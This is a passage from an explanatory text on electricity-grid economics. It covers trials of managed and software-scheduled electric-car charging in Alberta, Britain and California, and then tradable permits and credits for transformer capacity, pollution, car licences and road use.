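The first four rows are percentages of each group's level before the trial. Overload is the energy drawn above the limit. Peak and off-peak hours each cover half the day, so their figures can be added together. Total overload rose by about a tenth under the time-of-use tariff and fell by nearly half under managed charging.

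Managed charging did this while hardly changing when the average car charged. It relieved the transformers mainly by keeping neighbours from charging at the same time, so it moved much less demand than the time-of-use tariff did out of the evening, when power stations are under strain. Software could be set to do both, but the experiment did not test this.

Of the 32 cars that left the trial, 20 were in the managed-charging group, nine in the time-of-use group and three in the control group. Nine of the 20 were Teslas that lost their connection after the carmaker's system blocked Optiwatt and forced a password reset. Without those nine, the dropout rates of the managed and time-of-use groups were not significantly different. But their owners might have reset their passwords if they had been happier with the scheme, so Bailey and colleagues recalculated the results as if every car that left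 had gone on charging like a control car. On that assumption, managed charging cut peak overloads by 57% instead of 66%, and its advantage over the tariff in off-peak hours barely changed.

The imaginary transformers are a more serious limitation. Real neighbours may work similar hours and commute along the same roads, so their cars might charge at the same time more often than cars picked at random from across a region. However, the tariff's effect stayed about the same when the economists regrouped the cars by their charging habits. They also set tight limits more often than loose ones so that the software would have to act often enough, which means the overload figures would differ on a street with plenty of spare capacity. Comparing the highest demand avoids most of that problem. An overload also need not cause a blackout, because a transformer can briefly carry up to twice its rating.

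The trial could also understate the problem, since its reward was only 3.5 cents. The gap between peak and off-peak prices is 22 cents in Ontario and can reach about 50 Canadian cents on a Californian tariff for electric cars. The same pattern appears outside experiments. In data from 14 American cities, home charging among drivers on time-of-use tariffs is highest at midnight, when the lowest price often begins.

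Other devices cause shadow peaks too. In *Take the Load Off*, electricity use jumped after each event as water tanks reheated and cars resumed charging. Each household had its own event schedule, so the jumps were spread out. In a real shortage, a utility would probably call on every household at once, and the jumps would coincide.

### Why a finer price can make it worse

An hourly price follows the real cost of power more closely than a time-of-use tariff, but it doesn't reflect the load on a street's transformer. Bailey and colleagues expect hourly pricing to make the surge on a street larger, though they did not test this. Under the time-of-use tariff, all eight cheap hours cost the same, so a car can start charging at two in the morning at no extra cost to its owner. Under an hourly price, three of those hours will be cheapest. Every car that needs three hours of charging will charge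 then, because spreading the charging out would cost its owner more.

A price that protected the transformer would have to differ from street to street, because one transformer may be full while the next has room. It would also have to change from minute to minute. With 50 kilowatts to spare, the surcharge should be zero while seven cars are charging and, when an eighth plugs in, rise just enough to make one owner wait. The size of that rise depends on whose cars are there and how soon they leave. If all eight chargers receive the higher price at once, all eight may stop, and they will all start again when the price falls.

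The company could avoid this by offering the price to one car at a time, as with the toll bookings described earlier, but it would then be close to scheduling the cars itself. Lavin and Hale (2026), in *How Improved Forecasting Can Increase the Bulk Power System Value…*, a study from an American national laboratory, count such individual prices as a form of direct control because most of them need repeated messages back and forth. Households may not want these prices either. Most seem to prefer a predictable bill, and few would be comfortable with one neighbour paying twice as much as another for electricity on the same evening.

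### Repairing the tariff

Simpler changes can remove much of the surge. The table applies them to the street with ten cars.

| Tariff or charging method | Highest charging load | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flat price | 42 kW | Most charging happens in the evening, when power is expensive |
| Cheap from 10 p.m. for everyone | 70 kW | Overloads the transformer |
| One hourly price for everyone | 70 kW | The same, and spreading out costs owners money |
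| Cheap from 10 p.m. for half the homes and from 1 a.m. for the rest | 35 kW | Neighbours pay different prices at the same hour |
| Charge on maximum power that makes owners halve their charging speed | 35 kW | Penalises fast charging even when the street is quiet |
| Cheap from 10 p.m., with each car charging slowly until 6 a.m. | 26 kW | A car may not be ready if its owner leaves early |

Staggered periods are the cheapest repair, since they need only a different timetable for each home. If both halves of the street get eight cheap hours, the second half's run until 9 a.m., which is little use to someone who leaves at four. The company also has to know which homes share a transformer and revise the groups as people buy cars. (Random delays built into the chargers would have a similar effect without giving neighbours different prices.)

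A fee on maximum power gives owners a reason to draw power more slowly, which an ordinary tariff does not. The ten cars need 210 kilowatt-hours a night, and at a given price per kilowatt-hour their owners pay the same whether the street draws that at 70 kilowatts or at 26. Suppose the company also charges $4 a month for each kilowatt of a home's highest demand. An owner who charges at 3.5 kilowatts instead of 7 can then save up to $14 a month, and the car still fills in six hours. Households in France, Italy and Spain already pay partly for the maximum power they sign up for. But the fee depends on each home's own peak, which may come when the transformer has spare capacity. It also doesn't stop chargers from starting together. With twenty cars instead of ten, all charging at 3.5 kilowatts, the load at 10 p.m. would again be 70 kilowatts.

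Lavin and Hale studied slow charging, which spreads a car's charging over all the hours that have the same price. A car that needs 8 kilowatt-hours in a four-hour cheap period would draw 2 kilowatts throughout instead of 8 in the first hour. The charger needs only the price timetable and the owner's departure time, with no communication between neighbours' chargers. Few chargers do this today, and a time-of-use tariff doesn't reward it, so an owner who might need the car at two in the morning has a reason to prefer charging quickly. Slow charging helps much less under hourly prices, because few hours cost exactly the same.

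Their other solution is to forecast charging better. Grid operators decide a day ahead which power stations to start. If they expect cars to charge at six but the cars charge at midnight, operators have to use expensive stations that can start quickly. Lavin and Hale simulated New England's grid in 2038, with 45% of cars electric, and compared operators who perfectly predicted how charging would respond to prices with operators who ignored that response. The table shows the yearly savings in power station running costs per participating car, relative to cars charging as soon as they park. The two price columns use whichever shared tariff, time-of-use or hourly, did better with a perfect forecast.

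| Charging planned within | Share of all cars taking part | Shared price, perfect forecast | Shared price, no forecast | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stop | 14% | $41 | $10 | $35 |
| Each stop | 27% | $32 | −$45 | $29 |
| Each stop | 45% | $20 | −$68 | $23 |
| A whole week | 14% | $62 | −$96 | $60 |
| A whole week | 27% | $33 | −$122 | $46 |
| A whole week | 45% | $11 | −$749 | $35 |

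A popular tariff can cost more than it saves if there is no forecast. A shared price combined with a forecast works about as well as direct control until a large share of cars can choose among all the hours of the week. Real forecasts are imperfect, but operators already predict total demand a day ahead to within 2% to 4%. A time-of-use timetable also stays in place for years, so operators can learn how cars respond to it.

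Hourly prices strain the grid more than the time-of-use tariff does. When 27% of cars planned their charging over a week, hourly prices made the steepest hourly rise in demand 240% larger than under unmanaged charging. The time-of-use tariff with slow charging made that rise smaller.

The simulation is somewhat biased against direct control. Lavin and Hale let cars responding to prices use all their flexibility, but let the controlling company offer only half of the cars' total, because adding up what individual cars can do overstates what they can do together. More importantly, the simulation leaves out local wires and transformers, where the Alberta tariff did its damage. An operator with a demand forecast can start another power station, but can't add transformer capacity at such short notice.

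The best solution therefore depends on the street. Baltimore's utility expected managed charging to cost about $50 per car each year before any payments to owners, far more than the $13 advantage of direct control over the tariff when 27% of cars plan over a week. But Lavin and Hale, who did not model savings on local networks and new power stations, put these possible savings at tens to hundreds of dollars per car each year. On a street whose transformer is near capacity, they could easily justify the cost.

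## Paying owners to let someone else control the device

Managed charging protects a street's transformer only if enough owners on the street agree to it. The Alberta trial could not show how many would, because everyone in it had volunteered. Two much larger experiments have since measured how many people accept the offer and what happens to those who do.

### What the owner agrees to

The owner first links the car to the operator's app and sets how full the battery must be and by when. After that, the owner only has to plug it in. The operator works out how many hours of charging the car needs and schedules them before the deadline, at times when power is cheap or the local network has spare capacity. *PCE EV Managed Charging Pilot Results* (Kobernick, 2025) gives the example of a driver who plugs in at 6:01 p.m. and wants the car by 4 p.m. the next day; the software doesn't start charging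 until 6:30 a.m. An owner who needs the car sooner can override the schedule.

The reward may be a lower electricity price, a fixed monthly payment, or a payment that depends on how often the owner overrides. Ramakrishnan, Hagerty and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging*, describe a trial with 58 drivers in Washington State. Each received $100 for joining and $10 for every month with no more than three overrides. They overrode the schedule 2.3 times a month on average, and every car that was plugged in for long enough reached its target charge. (EnergyHub, which sells the software, paid for the study.)

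The operator chooses the charging hours, but the arrangement is still an incentive, because the owner is selling that choice and can take it back on any night. An owner who finds the reward too small can refuse, which would not be possible if a law gave the grid company control of every charger.

In the pilot described in *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021), volunteers let the operator delay the end of charging by nine hours on average. But an operator can reschedule charging only while a car is plugged in, so NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, has tested paying owners to plug in more often.

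### A British tariff run by AI

Octopus Energy, a British supplier, sells a tariff under which its software decides when the customer's car charges. When a trial of the tariff began in 2024, electricity for the whole home cost 7.5 pence per kilowatt-hour from 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. and about 30 pence the rest of the time.

The trial's registered plan, *Price Sensitivity and the Welfare Impacts of Managed Charging* (Simpson, Metcalfe and Schein, 2024), covered 13,233 customers with electric cars. Octopus sent nothing to 2,205 of them and emailed 7,720 about the tariff's savings. Three other groups of about 1,100 each got the email and an offer of money: £5 a month, £50 a month, or £50 a month if they never overrode the software. The payments lasted three months, and none of the customers had been on a smart tariff before, according to Evison's *AI-managed EV charging ‘could save £650’ on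 bills*.

*AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tariff cut household electricity use in peak hours by 42%, and that all of that use moved to cheaper hours. Overrides accounted for only 2.3% of electricity use, according to Centre for Net Zero's *Forecasting the future of energy demand* (2025). *AI-managed EV charging could dramatically cut energy bills* (Middleton, 2025) reports that more than half of the households never used an override, and that 85% of those who switched to the tariff were still on it a year later. Octopus founded the Centre for Net Zero, which employed the investigators.

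The trial tested the software and the cheap night price together, so some of the 42% would probably have happened without the software. Once a household can buy power at night for a quarter of the daytime price, it has good reason to set a timer or run the dishwasher at midnight, even if nobody manages its car. Metcalfe and colleagues argue that the tariff was likely more efficient than a real-time price without AI, because overrides were so rare, but this rests on their theoretical model.

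Few customers took up the offer. Middleton reports that a simple email raised adoption by 3.4%, which presumably means about three more customers in every hundred joined. Those who joined saved around £340 a year on average.

### Twelve thousand households in California

In *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) ran an experiment with Peninsula Clean Energy, the electricity supplier for San Mateo County, California. They randomly assigned offers to 12,174 households that the supplier knew to own an electric car, mostly from vehicle registrations, without first recruiting volunteers. Some households could join a managed-charging programme and be paid between nothing and $40 a month. The top payment was about 15% of a typical electricity bill.

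| Monthly payment | Households in the study | Share that joined, in Burlig and colleagues | Share that joined, in Kobernick |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2,269 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| $5 | 1,663 | just over 2% | 3.1% |
| $20 | 968 | just over 4% | 5.0% |
| $40 | 532 | 4.6% | 10.6% |

The last column comes from the supplier's report. At $40, the report lists 62 sign-ups among 585 customers emailed, whereas the economists count 25 among 532. The economists left out homes with solar panels because the meters there do not show how much electricity the household uses. Including those homes raises their figure from 4.6% to 6.2%. Much of the remaining gap is probably people who signed up but never got their car connected, a problem Kobernick describes, though neither source explains the whole gap. Because the 4.6% is based on only 25 households, the true rate could easily be 3% or 6%.

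Raising the payment quickly becomes expensive, because the supplier also has to pay more to everyone who would have joined for less. About 42 in a thousand households join at $20 a month, which costs $840 in total. At $40, about 46 join, which costs $1,840, so each of the four extra members costs $250 a month. The difference between 42 and 46 could be due to chance, so the true cost per extra member could be much lower or higher. Paying $40 a month also comes to $480 a year per car, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate that managing a car's charging saves $65 to $400 a year, depending on the region.

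Some people seem to dislike handing over control, and others may dislike sharing their data or not want the bother. An app that only monitored charging, with no monthly payment, attracted 2.1% of the households offered it, about twice the uptake of unpaid managed charging. More than half of the recipients typically opened the supplier's emails, so many who declined had seen the offer.

About a fifth of the households that joined never let the software manage their charging but still collected their monthly payments. The others used it only occasionally. Burlig and colleagues found no meaningful change in electricity use at any hour across all the households that received an offer.

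They also offered other households a steeper time-of-use tariff, with the peak price 5 cents per kilowatt-hour higher and the off-peak price 5 cents lower. Only about 3% to 4% accepted, and this offer had no detectable effect either. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a supplier moved everyone to the steeper prices.

### Joining and being asked

The British and Californian results look contradictory, but 42% is the effect on people who joined, and the Californian result is the effect of making the offer. The two are related by

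effect of the offer = share who join because of it × effect on those who join

If 3.4% of the people who received the British email joined and cut their peak use by 42%, the average cut across everyone emailed was about 1.4%. A grid company that plans its power stations around a 42% cut from everyone emailed will be badly short of power.

Across all four payment levels in California, about 2.3% of the households offered managed charging joined. If each household that joined had cut its peak use by 42%, average peak use across all households offered the program would have fallen by 1%, or about 0.01 kilowatt-hours per hour. Even this experiment probably couldn't detect a drop that small, so the lack of a visible effect doesn't show that managed charging fails for those who use it.

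There are also reasons to think it moved less demand in California. Every household there was already on a time-of-use tariff, and Kobernick found that 75% of those who joined were on a special rate for electric cars, whose cheapest hours started at midnight. In a survey of participants, 85% of those who mainly charged at home already used a timer. The Californians had little evening charging left to move, whereas the British customers had never been on a smart tariff.

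The software did help reduce the surge that the timers created. Managed cars drew much less power than unmanaged ones between midnight and 4 a.m., and almost none during the evening peak. Owners chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

A single round of emails may also understate how many people will eventually join. Middleton cites an estimate that a quarter of British electric-car owners already use some form of smart charging. The trial did not include people who had already joined a smart tariff, so it measured how hard it is to persuade the rest.

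### How many of ten neighbours have to join

In the earlier example, ten cars on a street all start charging at 7 kilowatts when the cheap period begins at 10 p.m. If the transformer has 60 kilowatts to spare, eight can charge at once and an operator has to delay the other two. Enrolling 20% of owners would provide two cars per street on average, but some streets would have four and others none. If owners join independently of their neighbours, about a third must join before nine streets in ten have at least the two they need.

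| Spare capacity | Cars that can charge at once | Cars an operator must delay | Enrolment that protects nine streets in ten | Streets protected at 4.6% enrolment | Streets protected at 25% enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kW | 8 | 2 | 34% | 7% | 76% |
| 50 kW | 7 | 3 | 45% | 1% | 47% |
| 28 kW | 4 | 6 | 73% | almost none | 2% |

The table assumes that members never override and that everyone else starts at ten o'clock. Real transformers can have even less spare capacity. Ramakrishnan and colleagues model one that serves 11 homes and has about 9 kilowatts left at peak demand, enough to charge one car.

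Burlig and colleagues made a similar calculation for 173 local circuits in San Mateo County, most of which serve hundreds of homes or more. If 5% of households got a new 7-kilowatt charger and 4.6% of those owners joined, 56% of the circuits would stay within their limits. If 25% of households got one, only 9% of the circuits would. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that members never override the software and that the software schedules perfectly. But it also assumes that every new charger runs at full power in the busiest hour, which is pessimistic, since Kobernick found that fewer than half of the participants charged at 6 kilowatts or more.

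A trial under way in Canada may show whether a different offer does better. Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Residential EV Charging Flexibility Experiment*, plan to offer 4,676 households between $100 and $300 to avoid charging at peak times. Households will be able to choose between doing this themselves and leaving it to an app. The trial runs until spring 2027.

### Enrolling people automatically

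People rarely leave once they join. Only five households actively left the Californian managed-charging programme, and most British customers stayed for the full year. A regulator could therefore enrol every owner and let those who object opt out, which Burlig and colleagues note has greatly increased enrolment in other settings. If four owners in five stayed in, 97% of the streets in the table's bottom row would be safe, as long as they did not override much more often than volunteers do.

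Suppliers can't yet enrol car owners in managed charging automatically. They can move a customer to a new tariff without the customer's help, but to manage a car's charging they need access to the car, and they usually don't know which homes have one. Burlig and colleagues suggest a law requiring owners to register powerful home chargers, which would make automatic enrolment possible.

The inertia that keeps people from joining would also keep them from leaving, so a high enrolment rate would not prove that they were content. A nurse called out at two in the morning might learn about the scheme only when she finds the car nearly empty. The contract could guard against that by charging the battery to a safe level straight away and delaying only the rest. George Washington University's *Investigating EV Owners' Willingness to Participate in Smart Charging Programs* describes a survey in which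 such guarantees affected owners' willingness to join. Leaving must also be easy, because a scheme that takes a form and a phone call to leave is close to compulsory control.

Automatic enrolment also gives carmakers a great deal of power. The grid company learns from registration that a charger exists, but the manufacturer holds the car's battery level and charging history and guards them closely. Using the charger instead of the car would reach few homes, since Kobernick estimates that fewer than 10% of people charge at home with an internet-connected charger. In the Alberta trial, nine cars dropped out after Tesla blocked the operator's app. A regulator who wants managed charging to be the default would probably also have to give owners a legal right to share their car's data with an operator of their choice.

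### Whose interests the operator serves

An operator that controls thousands of cars has its own interests, which can conflict with the owners'. The Washington trial managed charging for the same 58 cars under two goals, for four weeks each. When the software minimised owners' bills under an assumed time-of-use tariff, 5% of charging fell in the tariff's expensive hours, compared with 12% when it minimised the cost of running the power system. The share rose because power is sometimes cheap to supply when the tariff is high. An owner who actually paid that tariff would lose money under the second goal unless the reward covered the difference.

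Neither goal protects the local network by itself, so the trial added limits on how much power groups of cars could draw together. The Californian software accounted for the owner's deadline, the electricity price, solar output and carbon emissions but had no such limits, so it could not have reliably protected a transformer even if everyone had joined.

The British tariff shows how this can go wrong. Peachey, a trade journalist, reports that one April the cars on it started charging in the early evening because wholesale prices were low. The low prices suited Octopus, which buys at wholesale, but local cables are usually busiest in the early evening. *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) documents this kind of surge in charging on a real network.

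The company that runs the local cables can respond by charging the operator for using them at busy times. UK Power Networks, which owns the cables in London and the surrounding regions, is testing such prices on more than 1,500 cars with Octopus and ev.energy, the firm whose app the Californian experiment used. An operator can follow a price that differs from street to street and changes by the minute, and still offer its customers a simple tariff. It can also stagger when the cars it controls charge, instead of shifting them all at once.

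That works less well when neighbours use different operators. Suppose a transformer can charge seven cars at once, and two operators manage five each. If each assumes it has the whole transformer to itself, both may start charging all five of their cars at midnight and overload it. Somebody has to divide the transformer's capacity between the operators.

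## Issuing permits that owners can trade

A grid company could divide a transformer's capacity between two charging operators by issuing permits. If the transformer can charge seven cars at a time, the company creates seven permits for every hour of the night, gives four to one operator and three to the other, and lets them trade. An operator whose customers leave late in the morning can then sell a midnight permit to a rival whose customers leave at five.

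### From a total to a trade

The regulator first sets the total number of permits and decides exactly what each one allows. A permit to use one kilowatt-hour on a certain street between five and nine in the evening protects that street's transformer, whereas a permit to own a charger does not, because the owner can run it at any hour. The regulator then gives the permits away or auctions them, and owners trade. At the end of each period, the regulator compares every owner's metered use with the permits they hold and fines anyone who is short. If the fine is lower than the price of a permit, some owners will pay the fine instead of complying, as some carmakers did under the fuel-economy standards.

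Suppose the homeworker and the nurse would each normally use 12 kWh in the early evening, and the grid company wants them to shift 10 kWh in total. It issues 14 permits and gives them seven each, so each initially has to shift 5 kWh. Shifting is harder for the nurse, so she buys three of the homeworker's permits at 80 cents each. She then shifts only 2 kWh, and the homeworker shifts 8.

| | Homeworker | Nurse | Both |
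|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of shifting 5 kWh each | $1.25 | $5.00 | $6.25 |
| Cost of shifting after the trade | $3.20 | $0.80 | $4.00 |
| Payment for three permits | receives $2.40 | pays $2.40 | – |
| Total cost after the trade | $0.80 | $3.20 | $4.00 |
| Gain from trading | $0.45 | $1.80 | $2.25 |

Trading stops there because shifting one more kilowatt-hour would now cost either of them 80 cents. Each neighbour shifts as much as under the 80-cent charge, but the company did not have to work out the price, and the nurse's money goes to her neighbour.

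How the company hands out the permits affects who pays whom, but not how much each owner shifts. If it had given all 14 to the nurse, she would have sold four to the homeworker. If it had auctioned them, it would have collected about $11.20. Regulators often give permits away to win over the people who would otherwise have to pay.

### Sulphur dioxide from power stations

In 1995, American power stations began trading permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Congress wanted to halve their emissions from the 1980 level. *The Market for Sulfur Dioxide Allowances* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2015) describes how the scheme worked. It first covered the 263 most polluting generating units, and from 2000 every unit above 25 megawatts, including about 1,100 that burned coal. Each unit received free permits equal to a target emission rate multiplied by the fuel it had burned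 in 1985–87. Those years had passed, so no plant could earn more permits by burning more coal. Plants could sell permits anywhere in the country or save them for later, but could not borrow from future years.

Chan and colleagues estimated that trading saved coal plants $250 million to $300 million in 2002, compared with a uniform emission limit that gave the same total emissions. Economists had expected more. *Sulfur Dioxide Control* (2000) forecast savings of $700 million to $800 million a year, and found that most of the fall in costs up to then had little to do with trading. Low-sulphur coal had become cheaper and technology had improved, and plants were free to take advantage of both. Schmalensee and Stavins, in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, trace much of the saving to the earlier deregulation of the railways. An emission limit that left plants free to choose their method would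 have captured a good part of that saving.

Trading also moved the pollution. Plants west of the Mississippi could buy low-sulphur coal cheaply from Wyoming and Utah, so they cut their emissions and sold permits to plants in the east, where far more people breathe the pollution. Chan and colleagues estimate that this made health damage in 2002 $2.4 billion higher than if every plant had emitted at the rate its own free permits allowed. The extra damage was roughly eight times the saving. They value each death at $6 million, but the extra damage would exceed the saving even at $1 million per death.

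The programme may still have done a great deal of good overall, because this comparison holds total emissions fixed and so leaves out the benefit of cutting them. But it shows how much harm can result when a permit covers a ton of emissions regardless of where it is emitted.

In December 2003 the government announced tighter limits for the eastern states, and permit prices rose sharply. A court later threw out the new rule. The market collapsed, which Schmalensee and Stavins blame on the court rulings and the regulations that followed. Plant owners who had saved permits for later had been relying on the rules staying the same.

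### Smog in Los Angeles

In 1994, Southern California's air regulator started RECLAIM, a market in permits to emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The regulator gave refineries, factories and power stations fewer permits each year. Unlike the sulphur market, RECLAIM barred plants near the coast from using inland permits, because the sea breeze carries coastal pollution over the rest of the region.

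*What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2012) compared plants in RECLAIM with similar Californian plants under ordinary rules. Emissions at the RECLAIM plants fell 20% relative to the others, and the changes did not vary significantly with the demographics of nearby residents. The comparison measures pollution, so it does not show how much money trading saved.

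*RECLAIM* (Moore, 2011) calls the permit market a failed experiment. Businesses had ten years to eliminate about 13,000 tons of pollution a year, and as the deadline approached they had eliminated 4,144. The regulator had issued more permits than plants needed in the early years, so few plants had a reason to install cleaner equipment. Even if the market missed its target, it may have done better than the rules other plants faced.

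The shortage came suddenly during California's electricity crisis in 2000, when old power stations ran far more than usual and needed more permits. Each permit was valid for only one year, so plants had no saved permits to use, and the average price rose from about $4,300 a ton in 1999 to about $45,000. Because the cap had become too expensive, in 2001 the regulator took the power stations out of the market for a time and charged them a fee per ton instead.

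### Car licences in Shanghai and Beijing

Several large Chinese cities limit the number of new cars by rationing licences. Shanghai auctions them. In November 2026, 20,384 people bid for 4,229 licences and the winners paid an average of 93,779 yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *11月份沪牌拍卖结果公布* (2026). Beijing allocates licences by lottery and does not let winners sell them. *北京今年首期油车指标超五成归“无车家庭”* (裴, 2026) reports 528,855 household applications and 2,546,598 individual ones for 9,600 ordinary licences in June 2026, or about 320 per licence.

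A lottery gives some licences to people who hardly want a car and turns away others who badly need one. Li (2018), in *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, used data on car sales to estimate people's willingness to pay for a licence and concluded that Beijing's lottery cost society 30 billion yuan (nearly $5 billion) in 2012 compared with an auction. An auction would also have raised nearly 20 billion yuan, more than the city spent on subsidies for public transport.

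One large advantage of the lottery was that it caused less congestion and pollution than giving licences to the people who would pay most for them. Those people tend to be richer, buy cars that use more fuel and drive more. Li estimates that this benefit was smaller than the loss from licences going to people who valued them less. If driving increased more steeply with wealth, the lottery could have been the better choice overall.

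In *The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy*, Qin, Quan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 937 people who had entered the lottery and estimated that switching to an auction would bring a gain of about 20 billion yuan. More than half said they would pay nothing for a licence even though they had applied for one, probably in protest, since 87% of respondents favoured the lottery. If so, the true gain is higher. Liu, Li and Shen found that the long odds lead households to enter at least four years earlier than they would if licences were unlimited, and that this early entry accounts for over half of the lottery's total cost.

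Beijing's ban on selling licences made trading harder but did not end it. VoxChina describes websites and car dealers that arrange licence rentals. It also notes that the average price of a new car in Beijing jumped by about 20% after the lottery began, while two nearby cities saw no similar jump at that time. This is consistent with lottery winners transferring their licences to richer buyers on a black market. A former head of the city's traffic bureau received a life sentence in 2015 for selling licences.

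In Shanghai's November auction, the lowest winning bid was only 79 yuan below the average, yet four out of five bidders lost. The city restricts opening bids and limits how far people can raise them, so bids bunch together and timing decides who wins. The cut-off time for the lowest successful bid came in the last second before the auction closed at 11:30. An auction like this selects winners partly by how fast they or their software can bid.

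Both cities also ration licences rather than driving, which is the wrong choice if the aim is to reduce traffic. A licence does nothing to discourage its holder from driving more, and neither does New York's daily toll once a driver has paid it.

### Credits for using the road

A travel credit targets the harm more closely because drivers spend it each time they use a busy road. Suppose the two-road town gives each of its thousand drivers one credit a day. The short road costs two credits and the long one is free. The thousand credits are enough for 500 trips on the short road, which gives the best possible split. *A Modeling and Optimization Framework for Fostering Modal Shift* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to limit driving in a model city. The share of people who drive equals the credits each person receives divided by the credits a trip costs.

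The market then sets the price. The short road takes half an hour less, so the two credits it requires sell for the value of half an hour, or 15 minutes each. A driver on the short road travels for 30 minutes and buys one credit, while a driver on the long road travels for an hour and sells one. Counting the credits, each trip is equivalent to 45 minutes of travel, compared with an hour before the scheme. Under the toll, drivers were no better off until the town refunded the money. Credits need no separate refund, because the money passes from one driver to another.

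Hai Yang and Xiaolei Wang worked out the general theory in *Managing Network Mobility with Tradable Credits* (2011). They showed that a regulator can set credit charges for each road in a network that lead selfish drivers to the social optimum, without collecting any money itself. The regulator still has to know the delay curve to set the charges and the total number of credits. The charges can also vary with the time of day. In *Assessing the impacts of tradable credit schemes through agent-based simulation* (2025), each of 19,000 simulated drivers starts with 72 credits and a trip can require up to 160, so anyone who wants to travel when the charge is highest has to buy credits from people who travel at other times.

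Field tests have been small. In *Tradable permits to manage urban mobility*, Brands, Verhoef and colleagues (2020) tested a market with real money and imaginary trips, designed to keep trading simple and discourage speculation. They argue that credits are easier to introduce than tolls because drivers as a group pay nothing to the government. *Pcoins for parking* (Brands, Verhoef and Knockaert, 2021) describes a later eight-week experiment with actual parking spaces at a Dutch employer. *The impact of tradable rush hour permits on peak demand* (Geng, Brands and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of rush-hour permits on a campus, and *Evaluating tradable mobility credits for CO2 reduction* (Waldorf, Servatius and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-week trial by the Technical University of Munich. In 2024, Loder and Bogenberger knew of no use of travel credits outside such experiments.

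The most ambitious trial took place in the Finnish city of Lahti in 2020. A phone app detected how people travelled and calculated their carbon emissions. According to the City of Lahti's *Motivating Citizens to Reduce Their Mobility Emissions Through Personal Carbon Trading*, each participant received an allowance that took account of children, health and distance from services. People who stayed below their allowance earned virtual euros to spend on discounts, and people who went over it paid nothing. About 2,500 people registered, but only 100 to 350 used the app in any given week.

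The price of carbon started at €0.10 a kilogram and rose to €0.50 and €0.75 in some weeks, with no visible effect on emissions. Only 37% of users noticed the change. An ordinary petrol car emits roughly 2 kilograms over ten kilometres, so leaving it at home for such a trip earned about 20 cents at the starting price and €1.50 at the highest. Participants' emissions fell during the autumn, but COVID-19 was spreading again, and emissions also fell, though less, among people who used the app without joining the scheme.

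About a third of participants who answered the final survey said the app had made their travel more sustainable, and they credited information about their own emissions more than the price. A fifth admitted to cheating, for example by leaving the phone at home. City of Lahti reports only 47 respondents to these questions, so a fifth is about ten people.

The Lahti trial did not really test trading, because it had no market in which participants could trade with each other (Turner 2021, *CitiCAP Journal 6*). Turner nevertheless calls personal carbon trading a viable way to influence behaviour. The trial supports the weaker conclusion that an app can track people's travel, keep accounts and pay small rewards.

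Larger rewards, or a different population, may do better. *Demand-side decarbonisation at scale via MaaS-integrated carbon incentives* (2025) found that among participants using a travel app that rewards people for cutting carbon, the low-carbon share of travel rose by about 20 percentage points compared with similar non-participants. Participants had chosen to enrol, so some may have planned to change anyway. The programme also had no cap, and nothing stopped other people from driving more as the roads cleared.

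A real cap would make allocating credits contentious. In Lahti, 91% of respondents thought the personalised allowances were fair. *Who Gets What?* (Hamm, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) found that people want allocations to reflect impaired mobility, care work and poor public transport above all. But a city that follows these preferences has to collect and check a lot of personal information, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their needs.

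### When software does the trading

The old objection to permits for households is that trading takes more effort than it is worth. The two neighbours together gain $2.25 from their trade, but if each spent ten minutes a night arranging it and valued that time at $20 an hour, the effort would cost them $6.67. Trading can also be confusing. After months in the Lahti scheme, up to a third of participants were still unsure how carbon trading worked.

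Chargers could make the same trade in a fraction of a second and would detect every change in price. The nurse would only have to tell hers when she is on call. In the Canadian experiments with household devices, people saved far more power when the equipment acted for them than when they had to remember to act themselves. None of those experiments involved permits, and software leaves several other objections unanswered, but there is good reason to think it largely removes this one.

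A market can have too few traders to produce a sensible price. The homeworker would accept anything above $1.95 for the three permits, and the nurse would pay up to $4.20. With hundreds of traders, competition would settle the price near 80 cents per permit. With only two, each agent has a reason to hold out for a better price, and they may fail to agree before the evening is over. A faster agent can make more offers, but it can also bluff more persistently.

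Permit prices can also swing, because the number of permits stays fixed when demand changes. If a cold evening forces the neighbours to shift 15 kWh instead of 10, the price of a permit rises from 80 cents to $1.20. If shifting also becomes twice as inconvenient, it rises to $2.40. Agents with the same forecast could make the swing worse by all buying before the same cold evening. A regulator can cap the price by offering extra permits at a fixed price, which is sensible on a road but would allow an overload on a transformer that is already full.

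Hoarding is a danger when permits keep their value. An operator with spare midnight permits might refuse to sell them to a rival, whose customers would then have half-charged cars and might switch operators. Expiry dates prevent long-term hoarding. In the *Modal Shift* model, credits are valid only for the study period, which can be as short as one rush hour, so people have to use them or sell them. But saved permits also help a market through a bad year, and RECLAIM's plants suffered from having none. The best lifetime for a permit depends on the resource. A permit for tonight's transformer load would be no use tomorrow, because tomorrow's load has its own limit.

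Location is the hardest problem because the remedy makes the other problems worse. The sulphur market was large and active, and trading moved pollution to the places where it did most harm. A regulator can prevent that by dividing the market into zones, as Los Angeles did, or by requiring several permits from a remote area for each ton in a crowded one. Every restriction of this kind leaves fewer people to trade with. On a street with ten electric cars, only those ten households can trade the permits that protect the transformer. Agents can make their trades faster, but they can't add buyers and sellers.

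### Credits that money can't buy

Like tolls, tradable permits face the objection that rich people can pay more for the same need. Tolled fast lanes on American highways are nicknamed "Lexus lanes" for this reason. One reply, discussed earlier, is to help poorer drivers pay. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping money out of the market instead.

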